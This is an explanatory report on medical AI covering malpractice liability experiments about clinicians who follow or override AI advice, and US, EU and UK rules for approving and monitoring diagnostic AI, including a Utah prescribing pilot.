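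In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" but sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That could explain the effect of the 50% figure, but not that of the 1% figure, which makes a negative result look very reliable. Participants may have thought a radiologist who agreed with such a result had acted reasonably.

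A high rate of false alarms does not necessarily excuse a radiologist who dismisses an alert. If half of an AI's alerts for brain bleeds are correct, each one is a strong reason to look at the scan again.

The team's next experiment, published in March 2026, tested whether reading a scan twice would protect a radiologist from legal blame. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI's alert, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The figure was 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after the alert. The radiologist who read the scan twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, so the experiment can't show whether the extra reading or the earlier opinion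 mattered. It is also unknown whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

### Doctors who accepted standard advice

Tobia and colleagues had earlier found that doctors could reduce their legal risk by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. In March 2020, they asked American adults to judge a doctor who had chosen a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either the standard 900 mg dose or an unusual 4,500 mg dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, and higher ratings suggested less risk of liability.

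In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. In Germany they recruited physicians as well as lay people, because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

| Dose the doctor gave | US lay people, 2020 | US lay people, 2023 | German physicians | German lay people |
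|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The doctor who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating in every column, but that doctor had also given an unusual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, the AI's support raised the American rating by 1.22 points for either dose. In the repeat, it still raised the rating, but by only 0.42 points.

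Giving the standard dose did not fully protect a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the unusual one. In the 2020 sample, this doctor was rated slightly lower than one who followed that advice. In the later samples, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

### What the experiments agree on

Both lines of research found that lay people judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI that was right than for following one that was wrong. They differ on whether following the AI protects the doctor. The chemotherapy experiments always included an AI, so they can show that accepting its advice looks better than rejecting it, but not that accepting it leaves a doctor safer from blame than having no AI. Bernstein and colleagues included a group without AI, and found a clear penalty for disagreeing with the AI but no clear benefit from agreeing with it.

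The researchers also asked different questions. A radiologist who misses a bleed has overlooked something, while a doctor choosing a dose has made a judgment that others might share. A rating of 3.87 out of 7 would also be hard to convert into a chance of losing a lawsuit.

### Why a court might decide differently

Real jurors hear much more evidence than these participants did, including testimony from each side's experts, and they discuss the case with one another. A defense expert might explain why a competent radiologist could miss the bleed. Lawyers could also dispute the error rates that helped the radiologist in the experiment, since an AI's performance can vary between hospitals.

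A trial could also make jurors harsher. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI's mark on the scan could have a similar effect.

Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Tobia and colleagues point out that expected verdicts still matter because they affect what each side will accept in a settlement.

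Courts have decided a few cases involving medical algorithms, but too few to show how they treat doctors who override AI. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer avoided liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The ruling is more informative about developers' contracts than about what doctors should do when they disagree with the software.

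### A legal reason to follow advice that is probably wrong

Suppose an AI recommends the standard dose for a patient, and her doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that this advice is wrong. The wrong dose will harm her, whichever one it is. If the doctor follows the AI and harms the patient, he has a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit. If he overrides the AI and harms her, the chance is 50%. (These figures are invented, but the direction of the difference matches the experiments.)

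| For 100 such patients | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 60 | 40 |
| Lawsuits lost | 12 | 20 |

Overriding the AI would spare 20 patients but cost the doctor eight more lawsuits. On these figures, overriding becomes legally safer only when he is more than about 71% sure that the AI is wrong:

p × 20% = (1 − p) × 50%, so p = 50 / 70 = 71%

Between 50% and 71%, the patient's interest conflicts with the doctor's legal interest. Tobia and colleagues recognize this and argue that a high enough risk of harm should outweigh the legal incentive.

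The conflict can be sharper in radiology because following a false alarm rarely injures anyone badly enough to sue. Suppose a radiologist thinks only one in 1,000 alerts of a certain kind is a real bleed. Ordering a follow-up scan for all 1,000 would protect her from one possible lawsuit but give 999 patients a scan they didn't need. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety and further tests for patients.

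It is less clear how often doctors act on this incentive. Fear of blame alone could not explain how radiologists used the AI in the chest X-ray experiment. When doctors underrate an accurate AI, as those radiologists did, legal pressure to follow it could help patients.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether physicians diagnose differently when told who is responsible for errors. They randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analyzed results from 96, 24 per group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam. After each diagnosis, they saw advice from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) with its reasons, and could change their answer if it differed from the advice.

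The control group received no statement about responsibility. The full-responsibility group read that the physician was responsible, and the equal-responsibility group read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility. In the dynamic arrangement, the software displayed reminders about responsibility when the physician and ChatGPT disagreed.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
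|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

The dynamic arrangement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7) and brought confidence closer to accuracy. Making physicians fully responsible had no clear effect on either, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one. Equal responsibility made the gap between confidence and accuracy much wider. It may also have lowered accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance.

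Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may check less carefully, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The groups with equal and dynamic responsibility changed their answers about equally often, so the difference in accuracy probably came from which answers they changed. The reminders may have worked by prompting physicians to think again, regardless of who was responsible.

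The 4-point confidence gap is so small that it is probably the difference between each physician's average confidence and average accuracy. As with chatbots, a small average gap doesn't mean that physicians were less confident in their wrong answers.

The physicians knew what arrangement they were working under, and the statements had no legal force. Liu and Wu specified their analyses before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They also warn that physicians might ignore the reminders over time, as they do with frequent alerts.

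### Who should pay for an AI's mistake

Proposals for dividing liability differ in whom they encourage to prevent errors. Keeping the clinician liable gives her a reason to check the AI's advice, but also a reason to order unnecessary tests or follow advice she doubts. She also often can't correct the cause of an error, such as a model trained on the wrong patients. Even so, 41% of respondents in a European radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout* expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for AI errors, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

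The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to shift much of the liability away from physicians. Its framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's legal costs. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws protecting physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It argues in part that a physician may be unable to tell that a plausible recommendation rests on incomplete lab results.

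Under the AMA's policy, hospitals and other organizations that require a particular AI product would be responsible for the harmful errors it causes. Hospitals would then have a reason to test the tool on their own patients and allow time for a second reading. They might also call a tool optional while expecting everyone to use it. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring performance, because opaque software makes flaws hard to find.

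Makers are better placed to fix a faulty model, and liability would give them a reason to test it widely. The AMA also wants them to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations, beyond what regulators require. But a maker that is liable mainly for missed diseases could lower the alert threshold, leaving clinicians with more false alarms. And a physician fully protected from liability would have less reason to question the output. These are predictions about incentives, and Liu and Wu's trial tested only physicians.

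The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has proposed a different approach for AI that treats patients without a clinician supervising each case. Its model bill, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), would have a state license the AI company itself as a healthcare provider. The company would have a provider–patient relationship with people who rely on its service, which is normally the basis for a duty of care. That would make it harder for the company to argue that a doctor made the final decision. However, if the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

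## US and European rules for approving and monitoring diagnostic AI

Lawsuits deal with harm that has already happened, while regulators try to prevent it by deciding what evidence a company needs before it can sell a diagnostic tool and what it has to monitor afterwards. Suppose a company has trained a neural network to mark possible lung nodules on chest X-rays. Most of these small spots are harmless, but some are early cancers. A radiologist then decides whether the patient needs a CT scan.

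### Getting clearance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis. Such software has three main routes to market. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. For 510(k) clearance, a company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective.

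The imagined lung-nodule software would take the 510(k) route. Such software once needed premarket approval, but the FDA proposed a lighter classification in 2018 (AuntMinnie, *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*) and adopted it in 2020. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that 510(k) is the main route for AI devices and that radiology has more of them than any other specialty. A closely similar tool reached the market in September 2026. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, including lung nodules. It uses a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

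Clearance still requires evidence about the new software. For this type of device, the FDA's rules require the company to show that radiologists do better with the software than without it. Companies usually do this with a reader study, in which several radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the software's marks. The company also tests the software alone.

The evidence required also depends on what the company says the software is for. If the software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue, or estimated the chance that a nodule was cancer, it would belong to a different category and need different tests. To add one of these functions later, the company would normally have to apply again.

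### The petition to skip FDA review

In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies that already had a clearance for one type of radiology AI sell new products of that type without another 510(k), provided they monitored the products after sale and met other conditions. The petition covered four types of device, including the lung-nodule software's type. The FDA refused it on April 1, 2026.

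Harrison.ai's case is mainly about delay. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company's reply to the refusal, says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may go unread for hours. If good software could find a cancer sooner, delaying its approval by a year for paperwork would also harm patients, though nobody would record that harm as a device failure.

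The FDA answered that a clearance for one product doesn't prove a company can develop the next one properly. In support, the agency cited its record under one product code for this kind of software, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under that code. Each hold was at least partly because of problems with the methods or results of performance tests, and many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software.

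Harrison.ai uses the same figure to argue that the FDA should rethink its expectations, because bad companies are unlikely to explain such a consistent failure rate. Either reading is possible. Holds are common in device review, and some may concern how a company described its test more than how the software performed. The FDA could help settle this by publishing how often a hold led a company to change its software, its test or its claims.

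The sharpest disagreement is over reader studies. Harrison.ai supports a proposal to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, arguing that reader studies are expensive and that clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". The experiments on mammograms and chest X-rays undermine the second argument, because radiologists relied on AI too much or too little, and testing the software alone would have missed both problems. The company makes a stronger argument that reader studies can differ from ordinary practice, because they often include far more disease than a radiologist normally sees.

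Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to give more weight to data from other countries. That could add many more patients to the evidence, but the sepsis network performed well in America but poorly in Berlin, which is a reason to require some local data too.

Most of the public comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that it would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones, and that prospective trials of AI devices are scarce. Prospective trials follow new patients as they receive care, rather than using old records or images as retrospective tests do. The American College of Radiology took a more conditional position, listing the safeguards it would want if the FDA granted the exemption. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*, these included narrower eligibility and mandatory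 participation in outside registries.

In January 2021, US health officials proposed ending 510(k) review for several kinds of AI, including software that detects lung abnormalities on CT scans. The next administration dropped the plan, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports, but the idea may well return.

### How much testing lies behind authorized devices

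The FDA can authorize a product that the company hasn't tested in live care. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, the summaries didn't make clear whether there had been one.

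Many of the 505 reported studies included little information about their participants. Only 145 included results by sex, and 117 included results by age group. The lung-nodule company could report 90% sensitivity from a test in which only 10 of the 100 nodules were in patients under 50. If the software found 9 of those 10, its sensitivity in younger patients could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Publishing the subgroup result would at least let a hospital with many younger patients see how little evidence there was for that age group.

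These counts come from companies' public summaries, so some devices may have had more testing than the researchers could find. Retrospective studies of old X-rays can give a good estimate of the software's own accuracy if the X-rays come from representative patients, but they can't show how radiologists will respond to the software's marks during a shift.

Recalls offer some evidence of how AI devices perform after authorization. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

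Better testing might have prevented some of the recalls, but this is hard to infer from the recalls themselves, because companies don't choose at random which devices to test, and a widely used product has more chances to reveal a fault. Many AI devices also include hardware or ordinary software, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Nor does the number of recalls measure how often devices make errors, since software that misses more nodules in one hospital than in another, without anyone noticing, may never be recalled.

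### Changing the model after clearance

A company will usually want to update its software as it collects more X-rays. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission, but the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the original device. The current guidance on such plans dates from August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). A plan has three parts:

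1. The company describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the network each year on X-rays from new hospitals.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and release each change, including the result the new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the retrained network meets the agreed standard, the company can release it without a new submission. Otherwise, the company has to keep the old version or file one.

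This works only if the test data are protected from repeated use. Suppose the company trains 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 88%, and tests them all on the same 200 nodules. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 92% by luck alone. In practice, many of the versions would miss the same nodules, so the inflation would probably be smaller. A company that keeps choosing the best version on one test set will gradually overfit to it, and the chosen version's score would drop on new images.

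The FDA suggested such plans to Harrison.ai as an alternative to the exemption. The company replied that they don't solve its main problem, because adding many new findings would still require the same evidence. That objection is fair, but a plan to improve nodule detection is much easier to check in advance than a promise to detect a hundred other conditions.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices, covering a product's whole life from the choice of training data to monitoring after sale. The agency put the final version on its "B-list" of lower priorities for fiscal 2026. Such guidance describes what the agency expects but isn't legally binding.

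Device makers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their products after sale, but a missed nodule seldom looks like a malfunction. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if such software got worse. The FDA disagreed, giving the example that a radiologist who sees a mark on a mammogram often can't tell whether it is a true or false alarm without a biopsy. Lung nodules are similar, since it may take months of repeated scans to learn whether one is growing.

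### Software that clinicians are supposed to check

Some software doesn't need FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software can't analyze medical images, so the lung-nodule tool fails the first criterion. But a program that read the radiologist's written report and the patient's history and recommended a follow-up scan might qualify.

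The fourth criterion, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), requires the maker to intend that clinicians be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Because the criterion is about the maker's intent, a company can design its screens and instructions to allow this review without showing that clinicians actually do it.

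Whether doctors can check the basis for a recommendation depends on the software. If a program follows a published guideline in recommending a CT scan in three months for a smoker with an 8 mm nodule, a doctor can look up the guideline and confirm the nodule's size and the patient's smoking history. If a trained model combines 60 items from the patient's record into a risk of 14%, she can read the items but can't work out whether the model weighted them correctly. Chatbots' answers are even harder to check, because the reasons they give may be sensible but not be what produced the answer.

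The experiments give little reason to assume that clinicians will judge a recommendation independently because they can see the basis for it. Heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, and the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, although they could read its reasoning. A more realistic condition would require the maker to show that clinicians judge independently, for example by giving them some wrong recommendations with the usual explanations and measuring how many they reject.

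The FDA has moved toward lighter regulation. On January 6, 2026, it revised its guidance on the exemption for decision-support software, and it now plans to ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency did this without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The next day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The law firm Cooley calls the decision-support update incremental, but Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the agency's recent actions as a whole as a significant shift.

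Supporters argue that the 2022 version discouraged useful software by adding conditions that Congress never wrote. This legal objection is serious, but it is unrelated to whether clinicians can catch a wrong recommendation.

The rules for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, are not yet settled. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18 and asked for views on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI, both before and after sale. The agency proposes ranking these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the general idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

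### Selling the same software in Europe

European companies deal with two laws. The first is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) on medical devices, which already applies. It puts diagnostic software in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, so the lung-nodule tool would probably be in class IIb, the second highest. The company hires a notified body, an independent organization that national authorities have authorized to assess devices, to review the tool instead of a government agency.

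The company must present a clinical evaluation showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. It can use its own studies, published research or, under strict conditions, data on an equivalent device. It also needs a plan for collecting evidence after sale, and a class IIb device needs a yearly safety report. Manufacturers complain that notified bodies' prices vary and their timetables are unclear. New limits on assessment times will apply from 2027, although notified bodies doubt they have the staff to meet them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

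The second law is the AI Act, which classes an AI tool as high-risk if device law already requires an outside assessment of it. The lung-nodule software would therefore have to meet several further duties:

- The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the patients on whom hospitals will use the software. The law sets no minimum number.
- The instructions must state how accurate the software is and describe its known limitations, including its performance on particular groups where appropriate.
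- The design must let people oversee the software and override it. The law names automation bias as a tendency they should be aware of.
- Hospitals must assign oversight to trained staff, monitor the software's operation and keep its logs.

The duty on automation bias is unusual because few laws name a finding from experimental psychology. But awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that alerts could be wrong, but faulty alerts still misled many of them. A company could meet the duty more convincingly by testing whether its design helps radiologists reject the AI's incorrect marks.

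#### Does a patient have a right to an explanation?

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, gives the example of a patient who asks why a tool rated their lung nodule 87% likely to be cancer. She argues that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking an explanation but doesn't define a meaningful one. Even the legal basis is doubtful in this example, because the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers high-risk uses on a separate list, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

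Europe's data protection law doesn't clearly entitle patients to an explanation of a diagnosis made with AI. Its safeguards apply to decisions that software makes alone, and a radiologist normally makes the diagnosis. Ankolekar points out that a human's involvement can weaken the patient's claim to an explanation, even if that human simply deferred to the software. She suggests telling patients how confident the tool is, where it is known to perform poorly and what their alternatives are, which would be more useful than a heat map.

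#### When the duties start

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to the lung-nodule software. They were due in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were late. They now start on August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and on December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's separate list. Hospitals already had a duty to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but the same amendment weakened it to a duty to take measures to support such learning.

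The duties may change again before they start. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk duties would then no longer apply to devices directly, though the Commission could reintroduce specific ones through later legislation. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee voted on December 3, 2026 for a version that largely keeps the Commission's reform of device law. The full Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text.

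MedTech Europe, an industry group, says in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a separate AI assessment would repeat work without adding any useful safety check. For example, the maker of cancer-detection software must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product under medical device law. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, responded to the vote by warning that AI Act exemptions and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both groups have a financial interest, since manufacturers pay for the assessments that testing organizations sell. CPME (2026), a committee of European doctors' associations, asked lawmakers for stability and more guidance within the existing rules.

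Device law and the AI Act overlap only partly. Device law requires evidence that a tool is safe and works, while the AI Act specifically requires representative training data and protection against automation bias. If lawmakers remove the overlap, they could write those two requirements into device law.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | FDA | Notified body |
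| Main evidence | At least as safe and effective as an earlier device; readers do better with the software | Clinical evaluation showing that benefits outweigh risks |
| Maker's duties after sale | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Report serious incidents, collect further evidence and write yearly safety reports |
| Rules specific to AI | Mostly non-binding FDA guidance | AI Act duties from August 2, 2028, unless lawmakers change them |
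| Hospital's duty to monitor the AI | Mostly voluntary | AI Act duty from the same date |

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its regulator, the MHRA, treats diagnostic AI as a medical device. Great Britain accepts many devices that already meet European rules, and makers there have had stricter duties to monitor products after sale since June 2025. The EU's device rules still apply in Northern Ireland. Alattal and colleagues describe the heart-attack models of an expert group that the MHRA convened. They note that it is unclear how to apply clinical evidence requirements to AI, and recommend choosing an interpretable model when it performs as well as an opaque one.

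### What hospitals do voluntarily

Once the software has clearance, an American hospital decides for itself how to test and monitor it. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They ask hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, find out how a vendor tested its product, check for bias, train staff and keep monitoring quality once the AI is in use. They also encourage hospitals to report safety problems confidentially, so that others can learn from them.

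The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It also lets hospitals choose how closely to monitor each tool, based on the risk. That flexibility makes sense, because scheduling software doesn't need the same checks as software that looks for cancer.

A large academic center can assign a team to test the software, but a small hospital may not be able to do much testing because collecting and confirming enough nodules could take months. Registries that pool results from many hospitals, as the American College of Radiology wants, could reduce the work for small hospitals and would reveal rare failures sooner. A few hundred local cases would still be needed to show that the software works on a particular hospital's patients.

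### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah is trying a different approach in a pilot that lets AI software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The software can prescribe only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the software's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

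The numbers 100 and 500 can be translated into error rates. If the software makes a serious error in a share p of patients, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If software makes no serious errors in 100 patients, its true error rate could still be about 3%. If it makes none in 500, the rate could still be about 0.6%. Software with a true rate of 1% would make no serious errors in its first 100 patients more than a third of the time, but would make none in 500 less than 1% of the time. Even a rate of 0.6% would mean 600 serious errors if 100,000 people used the service.

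These limits depend on the physicians noticing every error. They may not, because people who approve one plausible prescription after another tend to defer to software. The state could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue during the first stage, when a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it.

The weekly sample has to be large enough to catch later deterioration. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the rate of serious errors rises to 2%. She has about a one in three chance of seeing a serious error in a given week, so it would take three weeks on average to see the first one, and longer to be sure it wasn't an isolated case.

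Loosening oversight in steps suits acne treatment because the software has few options and most mistakes do limited harm. This approach would be much harder to use for lung nodules. If 1 chest X-ray in 100 shows a cancer, the first 100 patients will include about one cancer and the first 500 about five. Software that found all five could still miss nearly half of the cancers among later patients. Testing it on 500 cancers would take about 50,000 X-rays, and the hospital would have to follow the patients long enough to find cancers that both the software and the radiologist had missed.
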